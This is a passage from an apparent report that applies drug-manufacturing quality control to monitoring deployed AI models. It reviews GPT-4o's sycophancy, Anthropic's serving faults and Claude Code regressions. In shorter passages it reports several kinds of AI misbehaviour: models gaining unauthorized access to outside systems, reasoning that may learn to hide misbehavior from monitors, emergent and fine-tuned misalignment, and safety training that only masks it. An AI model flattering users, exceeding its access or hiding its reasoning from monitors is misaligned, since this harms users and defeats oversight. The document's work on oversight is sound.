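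Pazhayattil's working group distinguishes three explanations for a result outside the control limits. The result may come from an isolated event outside the process. It may reflect common-cause variation, in which case the company may be justified in revising the limits. Or it may have a special cause, which the company has to find and remedy. AI laboratories should be wary of revising the limits, because that is the easiest way to silence an alarm.

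### Checking the measurement first

US rules require an investigation whenever a drug test gives a result outside the specification. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends starting in the testing laboratory. A supervisor goes over the procedure with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and solutions. The analyst should keep the original test preparation so that staff can run it again if they suspect a brief instrument malfunction.

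If the supervisor finds clear evidence of an error, a retest replaces the original result, though the company keeps both on file. Otherwise the company opens a full investigation. It reviews the production records, looks for earlier occurrences and considers whether other batches, including those already on sale, have the same fault. The investigation continues even if the company rejects the batch. If a batch of an approved drug fails after distribution, the company must report it to the FDA within three working days, unless it shows in that time that the result was invalid.

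An AI laboratory can do the first step in hours, because stored responses don't degrade. It can rerun the grader on them, have people read the flagged turns, and test the grader on its reference set. It should also check that nobody changed the sampling weights or the risk filter. If it finds no error, it should treat the rise as real.

### Testing into compliance

FDA inspectors have found companies that retested a sample until it passed and ignored the earlier failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. A company must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

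A passing retest also doesn't cancel a failure unless someone has found a laboratory error. The company may not average the failing result with the retests either. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of its labeled strength. A first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak.

The rule has exceptions. The FDA describes a batch that tested at 89.5% and then between 98.8% and 99.1% on seven retests. The company might release it, but only if a full investigation found that the production records, the product's history and the other tests all agreed with the retests.

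Retesting is more tempting in AI evaluation because it takes so little effort. A model's responses are partly random, so an engineer who dislikes a result can run the test again, reword the prompts or try another grader. Under the upper-bound rule for specification limits, a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time. If the laboratory draws a new sample after every failure and stops at the first pass, the model has a 40% chance of passing within 10 samples (1 − 0.95^10) and a 64% chance within 20.

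The laboratory should therefore set the number and size of retests beforehand and log every run automatically. Taking one confirmation sample after an alarm is acceptable if the plan already specifies its size and cutoff. Discarding an outlier is unacceptable because a conversation with 20 violations may be what the monitoring is meant to detect.

### A response plan for a model

A written plan could look like this, using the severity classes from the discussion of specification limits. The deadlines are illustrative.

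| Alarm | Who is told, and when | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| A rate passes its alert limit | The monitoring team, at its next meeting | Check the grader and take the confirmation sample |
| A rate passes its action limit but not its specification limit | The lead engineer and a safety reviewer, the same day | Halt other changes and any gradual rollout, and look for the cause |
| A minor or moderate violation exceeds its specification limit | The same people and the executive responsible for the release, within four hours | Roll back any recent change that coincides with the rise |
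| Serious failures exceed their limit | The safety lead on call, within 30 minutes | Suspend the tool or feature involved |
| One credible report of a critical failure | The safety lead and someone with authority to stop the service, within 30 minutes | Suspend the feature before confirming the cause, or the whole model if no single feature is responsible |

Thirty minutes is a realistic deadline for automated monitoring to issue an alert. OpenAI aims to do so within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI escalates likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity.

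Suspending a feature or halting a rollout corresponds to quarantining a batch. An AI laboratory can do either before it knows the cause of the alarm, but it should keep a copy of the faulty configuration running in isolation so that it can investigate, just as a chemist keeps the test preparation. If new users caused the rise that triggered the alarm, a rollback won't help, and the laboratory may need to restrict a tool or add a filter instead.

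After the immediate response, staff break the rate down by configuration, hardware, customer and kind of request. They then replay the affected conversations through the old and new configurations. If the fault disappears when they remove the suspected change and returns when they restore it, that change is probably the cause.

To close the case, the laboratory has to show that the fix worked. Suppose the rate of a violation rose from 20 to 40 per 100,000 turns and the fix returned it to 20. The laboratory would need to grade about 170,000 turns to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 30. For a rare failure, it can replay the situation that caused it. If the old configuration failed in 30% of replays, it would have only a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. The laboratory should also vary the situation, in case the fix works only on the original wording.

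OpenAI carried out a check of this kind in 2026, after a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The published account gives no counts, and the model did not always attempt the same action in a replay. A laboratory should count only the replays in which the model attempts the action, because the others provide no evidence that the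 safeguard works.

The laboratory also has to find out how far the fault extends. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Anthropic found no other cases as severe and notified everyone affected.

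Some cases have to close with doubts remaining. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during training, which can teach a model to hide misbehavior. Its analysis found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less revealing to monitors, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. A laboratory that closes such a case should record what it could not rule out and what evidence would lead it to reopen the case.

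### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off before launch. But the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

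OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and it edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

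A control chart of sycophancy could have caught the problem before launch. Suppose 1% of responses are normally sycophantic and the update doubled that. In 10,000 graded responses from the user trial, the laboratory would expect about 100 sycophantic ones, and the chart's upper limit would be 130. It would find about 200. After the launch, a chart would have saved at most two or three days. A chart of thumbs-up ratings might have made things worse by showing the update as an improvement.

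The response plan would also have failed here, because it starts with a measurement and OpenAI had none for sycophancy. The plan therefore also needs to require that if an experienced tester objects to a model's behavior, the laboratory tests for that behavior before launch. Two or three people could check several hundred responses for flattery in a day.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

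In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Three faults in the serving system were the cause, and the models' weights had not changed. The date comes from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | September 4, with the rollout ending September 18 | Affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
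| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to characters that should be rare | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | August 25–26 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |

Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Staff didn't immediately connect the complaints to the change. Different faults were affecting different models and hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025) notes that the company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the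 conversations they needed to see.

One overall chart would probably have missed the first fault for weeks. Suppose 2% of ordinary responses and 10% of responses from the wrong servers were bad. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, a sample of 100,000 responses would contain about 2,064 bad ones instead of 2,000, well below the chart's upper limit of about 2,133. If the laboratory had charted each server configuration separately, it would have expected 16 bad responses among the 800 misdirected ones, but there would have been about 80. That could have triggered an alarm in early August, as long as the grader recognized the bad responses.

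The second fault was easier to detect. Ordinary software can count English replies that contain Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Charting that count on live traffic might have shortened the fault from eight days to hours.

In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the bug. Before removing a workaround, a laboratory should show that the original failure no longer occurs without it on any of the hardware it uses. Anthropic fixed the bug by replacing the approximate calculation with a slower, exact one. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its production systems. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure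 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought Anthropic should also have added more ordinary software tests, which seems right for a fault in one calculation.

Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), also shows why a laboratory should check other models before closing an investigation. On September 9 the company listed the compiler bug as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it announced that Opus 3 had the same problem.

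### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, made similar complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces them to three overlapping changes around the models:

- On March 4 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers.
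- On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a limit on the length of responses to the system prompt. This made Claude's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the clearing bug from staff, who often used a different build from the public one. In early April, Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls, according to a press report, *Mystery solved* (2026).

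A control chart would have helped most with the clearing bug. A fixed set of test questions would have missed it unless testers left sessions idle for an hour, but a chart of production sessions that had been idle could have shown the decline. Better still, software could have counted how often each session's reasoning was cleared, which should have happened only once per idle period.

Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly worse results from the cut in reasoning, so the company needed a limit, set beforehand, on how much quality it would give up for speed, rather than an alarm.

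A chart of the length limit's effects would have come too late and been hard to interpret. Anthropic released the limit on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, when a laboratory might have started a new baseline anyway. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a laboratory would need to run about 3,800 tasks with each prompt (fewer if both prompts get the same tasks). If it ran 200, it would usually find no significant difference.

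Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the public version. The company should space out its changes, because three overlapping faults are much harder to diagnose than three separate ones.

### An alarm that seemed harmless

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was too familiar with users. A safety researcher had noticed the model mentioning goblins and asked colleagues to count the mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming and looked for the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

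The cause was a reward meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as any other. The mentions had also become more common in responses without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the coding assistant's prompt to suppress them.

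A chart would have added little to what OpenAI already knew in November. OpenAI needed a rule that a large unexplained rise requires a search for the cause even if the behavior is harmless, because the same training mechanism could spread something worse. A full investigation of every odd word would be an overreaction, but breaking the count down by personality takes little work. If goblins were already concentrated in one personality in November, that breakdown could have led OpenAI to the cause before the next models inherited the habit.

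### How far a correction reaches

OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for its users in about a day, but a drug company can't replace a product that quickly. In the heparin case, Baxter began its recall eight days after investigators linked the reactions to its product. A recall notice has to go through wholesalers to hospitals and pharmacies, and sometimes to patients, some of whom have already taken the drug. Staff must find and remove the affected lots, and the company has to make replacements.

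A hosted model isn't always quick to fix, though. Anthropic's correction to its request routing took two weeks to reach every platform. In most of these cases, finding the fault took longer than reversing it. A laboratory can at least prepare by keeping the previous configuration ready to run and practicing the switch back to it.

A rollback also doesn't retrieve an email that an agent sent or repair code that an assistant wrote after losing its earlier reasoning. For serious faults, the laboratory should use its records to identify the affected conversations and warn those users. Someone who let Claude Code edit a payment system in early April would want to know which sessions were affected.

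Models with published weights are the hardest to correct. Roetzer pointed out in a Marketing AI Institute article discussing GPT-4o that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in this way. The developer can withdraw the download, issue a warning and publish a better version, but existing copies, including modified ones, will keep working. Companies that host the model can choose whether to switch to the new version. The developer usually can't see the traffic, so it may never learn that the model is misbehaving.

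A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand. It could host the model itself for several months, chart its behavior and correct any faults before releasing the weights. This hosting period would still miss people who wait for the download because they want to use the model unobserved.

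## Requalifying after a change, and who reviews the record

Requalification means repeating some or all of the pre-release testing after a change. It matters because several of the faults in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began with a change, and fixing a fault usually requires another. A laboratory that repeated every test after each edit to a system prompt would struggle to improve its product, so it has to decide how much testing each change needs. Drug makers follow rules that classify changes by the harm they could do.

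### How drug rules grade changes

eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the US rule for approved drugs, requires a manufacturer to notify the FDA of every change to the conditions in its approved application, except variations the application already allows. The manufacturer must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the resulting product. How early it must notify the agency depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

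| Potential for harm | When the company may distribute the product | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | After the FDA approves the change | A new sterilization method, or a new synthesis that may alter the impurities |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | Some changes to the container |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives notice | An added test, or a stronger warning on the label |
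| Minimal (minor change) | At once, with details in the next annual report | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

A drug with a different active ingredient needs a new application. The FDA (2004) wrote these categories to carry out a 1997 law. The European Union also grades changes by risk, from Type IA (minor, with minimal impact) to Type II (major), according to MedPath's *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management*.

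The US rule makes it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them. A company can add a test immediately, but relaxing a limit generally requires 30 days' notice or prior approval. A company can also agree with the FDA in advance on a protocol that sets out the tests and pass criteria for a particular type of change. Later changes of that type may qualify for a lower grade.

Strict grading discourages improvements. Drug companies made this argument to the FDA when it considered revising the rule. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they said lighter filing requirements would encourage better risk management and quality systems.

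The grades also depend on someone foreseeing a change's effects. A new synthesis counts as major if it may affect the impurities, but Huahai overlooked that risk when it changed the solvent for valsartan. AI laboratories are even worse at predicting side effects, so they should grade a change mainly by its type and less by the effects its designers expect.

### Small changes with wide effects

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a relatively small set of examples. It can alter behavior that has nothing to do with those examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Kaplan notes that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. This suggests that the model had also picked up something about the intent behind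 the code.

The effect of fine-tuning on alignment varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In a study by Dickson that Kaplan cites, nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07%. That is a tenfold increase, but a laboratory would need about 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format, as many business customers do.

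Harmless training data can also cause damage. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The researchers tried three kinds of training data:

- Ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service, made GPT-3.5 Turbo willing to follow nearly any harmful instruction.
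- Ten examples with no toxic content, which taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models.
- Ordinary collections of helpful answers, such as the public Alpaca and Dolly datasets, also weakened both models' safety training, though less.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less careful. They tested old models, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies that found the same problem with benign data. It also points out that filters for toxic content can't remove examples that contain none. A laboratory that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore can't rely on screening their data and has to test the resulting models.

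The choice of test matters too, because later training can hide the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on benign data made misaligned models look normal on general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original harmful training. Kaplan describes a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model extra safety training on chat-style prompts. It then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. After fine-tuning, a laboratory should test the model on agent tasks and on prompts that resemble the training data, especially if the fine-tuning was meant to repair a fault.

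### Changes behind an unchanged name

People outside the laboratory may not know that a model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The drop is weaker evidence of a decline in mathematical ability than it seems, because half the numbers were prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so it was bound to get about half right. It had mostly stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Still, a business whose software depended on those answers would have had a serious problem. The comparison was possible because OpenAI had kept both dated versions available.

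A more recent case involved a model name that OpenAI can assign to a new version without notice. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-5. They ran these tests through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared the results with another project's tests in August, which used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behavior such as flattery and encouraging delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behavior such as disagreeing with the user. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

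Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different people ran the two sets of tests. But GPT-4o's results through the API hardly changed between August and October. If a difference in the test setup had caused the reversal, those results should probably have changed too.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where most people use the models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI's documentation had presented the two versions as equivalent. A laboratory that requalifies a model only through the API has therefore not requalified the chat product. It should also give each configuration a name that always refers to that configuration, and notify customers before a general name such as "latest" switches to a new one.

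### A grading scheme for models

A scheme for AI models could look like this. The replay and question counts come from the earlier sampling plan.

| Change | Grade | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a new training run | New product | Full qualification, then a month of heavier sampling |
| Fine-tuning, however small the dataset | Major | Full qualification, plus prompts that resemble the new training data |
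| A new tool, or wider access for an old one | Major | Trial runs in a copy of a customer's system, planted forbidden commands, and a new baseline for the turns affected |
| A reasoning setting that the laboratory has not tested | Major | All fixed questions and a full replay at that setting |
| An edit to the system prompt | Moderate | Replay of 200,000 conversations through the old and new versions, 1,000 fixed questions and a gradual rollout |
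| A new router, memory system or search index | Moderate | The same, with extra sampling of the requests affected |
| Serving software or hardware that should leave answers unchanged | Minor if the outputs match, otherwise moderate | A direct comparison of outputs on every type of hardware |
| A stricter filter, or less access for a tool | Immediate | Release first, then check for needless refusals and new faults |

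Grading 400,000 replayed responses at one cent each would cost $4,000, so a laboratory could afford the replay for every moderate change. The 1,000 fixed questions are cheaper but less sensitive. If a model normally fails 50 of them, the laboratory has a little under an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80 failures.

When the serving software changes, the laboratory can run stored text through the old and new versions and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. This doesn't need a grader and can reveal faults too small to show up in a misbehavior rate. If the quality reviewers approve a protocol in advance that sets the tests and the permitted differences, engineers can move the model to new servers without a separate review each time.

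The table includes routers and memory because they can change an answer without changing the model. A router decides which model handles a request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that evaluation should cover the whole deployment policy, including when the system looks something up, calls a larger model or declines to answer. They also warn that a system short of computing capacity may drop part of a conversation or switch off a checking step. Users then get a different configuration even though nobody has edited anything. The laboratory should record these fallback modes as separate configurations and test them before they are needed.

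Small changes can also add up. If ten edits to the system prompt each raise the misbehavior rate by 5%, the rate goes from 20 to about 33 per 100,000 turns (1.05^10 = 1.63). Detecting the first edit's effect would take about 32 million graded turns under each version, so all ten edits would probably pass. Replaying 200,000 conversations through the original and latest versions would have about a 70% chance of revealing the total increase. The laboratory should compare each new configuration with the last one that went through full qualification, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

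### The quality unit and the periodic review

Engineers who want to ship a change shouldn't also decide how serious it is. US drug rules require every manufacturer to have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, finished product, procedures and specifications. The unit also reviews production records to make sure staff investigated any errors. An AI laboratory could give a similar unit the power to grade changes and block releases, and have it report to someone other than the head of the product. Such a unit might still have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it would have had less reason to want the launch.

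At least once a year, a US manufacturer must also review each product's records, including those for a representative number of batches and for complaints, recalls and investigations, to see whether the specifications or the process need to change. Many AI models are replaced within a year, so a laboratory should review a model's records monthly or quarterly. The reviewers would look at all changes since the last review, the alarms and complaints, the graders' accuracy, and any cases that staff closed without finding a cause.

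A periodic review can find faults that don't show up in individual cases. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of departures from normal procedure in its plants. Quality staff approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. A review of several months' ratings then showed that one packaging site had never received a high rating, although some of its problems should have. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, and it gave low or medium ratings to reports without familiar words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

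Government inspectors provide a further check. According to archived FDA guidance on manufacturing changes, manufacturers must keep the relevant records readily available to inspectors, so they can see the raw results as well as the company's summary.

### How well drug makers comply

Little public evidence shows how many manufacturers carry out stage 3 properly. The FDA publishes counts of the problems its inspectors find, and one of the most common at drug plants is a quality unit that lacks written procedures or doesn't follow them. But inspectors give priority to plants they consider risky, so these counts can't show how common the problem is across the industry. In 2025, 14 years after the FDA published its guidance, a quality director at the drug manufacturer Vetter still found it necessary to explain in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Continued Process Verification Is Critical in Pharmaceutical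 Manufacturing* that passing the initial validation is "only one-half of the truth".

Evidence that stage 3 improves quality is also weak. Comparing companies that do it well with companies that do it badly would not settle the question, because a well-run company probably also has better equipment and more experienced staff. The case for continued verification rests mainly on reasoning and individual examples, some of which show its limits. Huahai approved its new valsartan process ten months after the FDA's guidance came out, yet missed the contamination for years.

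AI laboratories could get better evidence by testing their own monitoring. Someone outside the monitoring team could secretly introduce faults of known size into replayed traffic and record how many the team detects, and how quickly. If the team detected 18 out of 20, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence that its monitoring detects at least about 70% of such faults. A drug maker can't easily do this, since it would have to spoil real batches.

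### What AI companies have to show

Several laws and company promises now cover AI models after release, but few call for regular evidence of how a model behaves.

| Law or commitment | What the company must produce | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluations, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | No fixed schedule for repeating the evaluations |
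| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Monitoring after release, and updates to a report on each model | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on the model, and reports of critical safety incidents | On releasing a new or substantially modified model, and usually within 15 days of discovering an incident |
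| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | A public report on risks | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) | A safety case (an evidence-based argument that the model is safe) and a review | Reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and before release |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Outside audits | Companies must hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

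The EU code comes closest to stage 3. Companies that sign it agree to gather information after release, for example from users and outside evaluators, and to update their report if its safety argument no longer holds. But a company can skip the update due every six months if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. Drug makers keep collecting data even when they believe nothing has changed, because that belief may be wrong.

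The AI Act has a stronger monitoring duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life. The Act also has a provision similar to the FDA's protocols. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

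Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold may be a sensible way to avoid burdening small businesses, but it is a poor measure of risk, because the fine-tuning that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for 20 cents would fall far below it.

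California largely lets companies grade their own changes, but a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The law also concentrates on catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not normally cover a model that began to flatter users or invent facts twice as often. One provision does address behavior directly, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

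OpenAI's reviews before staff use a model and before its release resemble process qualification. Its monitoring of all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools is closer to continued verification. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires a company to publish a misbehavior rate, a limit for that rate, or the number of turns used to calculate it.

The outside auditors could fill part of this gap. According to a Reuters report of December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has more reason to be lenient than an FDA inspector. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose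 models itself, which is closer to a government inspection.

If an auditor picks 60 changes at random and finds that the laboratory graded and tested all of them as its own rules require, the rule of three lets the auditor be 95% confident that the laboratory mishandled fewer than 5% of its changes. The auditor should draw this sample from the serving system's automatic logs, because a list prepared by the laboratory would leave out any change that nobody recorded. The auditor should also rerun the graders on stored turns that it chooses itself.

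### Drug regulators' draft rules for AI

In July 2025, European drug regulators published a draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* for consultation. It covers AI models that are used to make medicines and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A manufacturer would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process in which it is used, and decide whether to retest the model. It would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. It would also have to monitor the model's performance and check whether the input data had drifted from the data the model was tested on.

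The section on test data would also require manufacturers to record which data they had used for testing, when, and how many times. An AI laboratory should keep the same record for its fixed questions, because engineers who repeatedly see the results may start adjusting the model to pass.

However, the draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice). For less critical work, a qualified person would have to make sure the output was suitable.

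Regulators can accept small differences in weight between tablets because a manufacturer can say in advance which properties of a tablet matter and how far each may vary. They demand identical outputs from software, and the draft asks for a comparable description of an AI model's inputs, including all common and rare variations. Nobody can yet write such a description for a general-purpose language model.

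The final text may not keep the exclusion. The draft received about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop that began on June 30, says that the consultation showed support for allowing generative AI and that the agency was still considering what to do. The agency asked experts how a manufacturer should validate a model that adapts, how safeguards can remain effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight.
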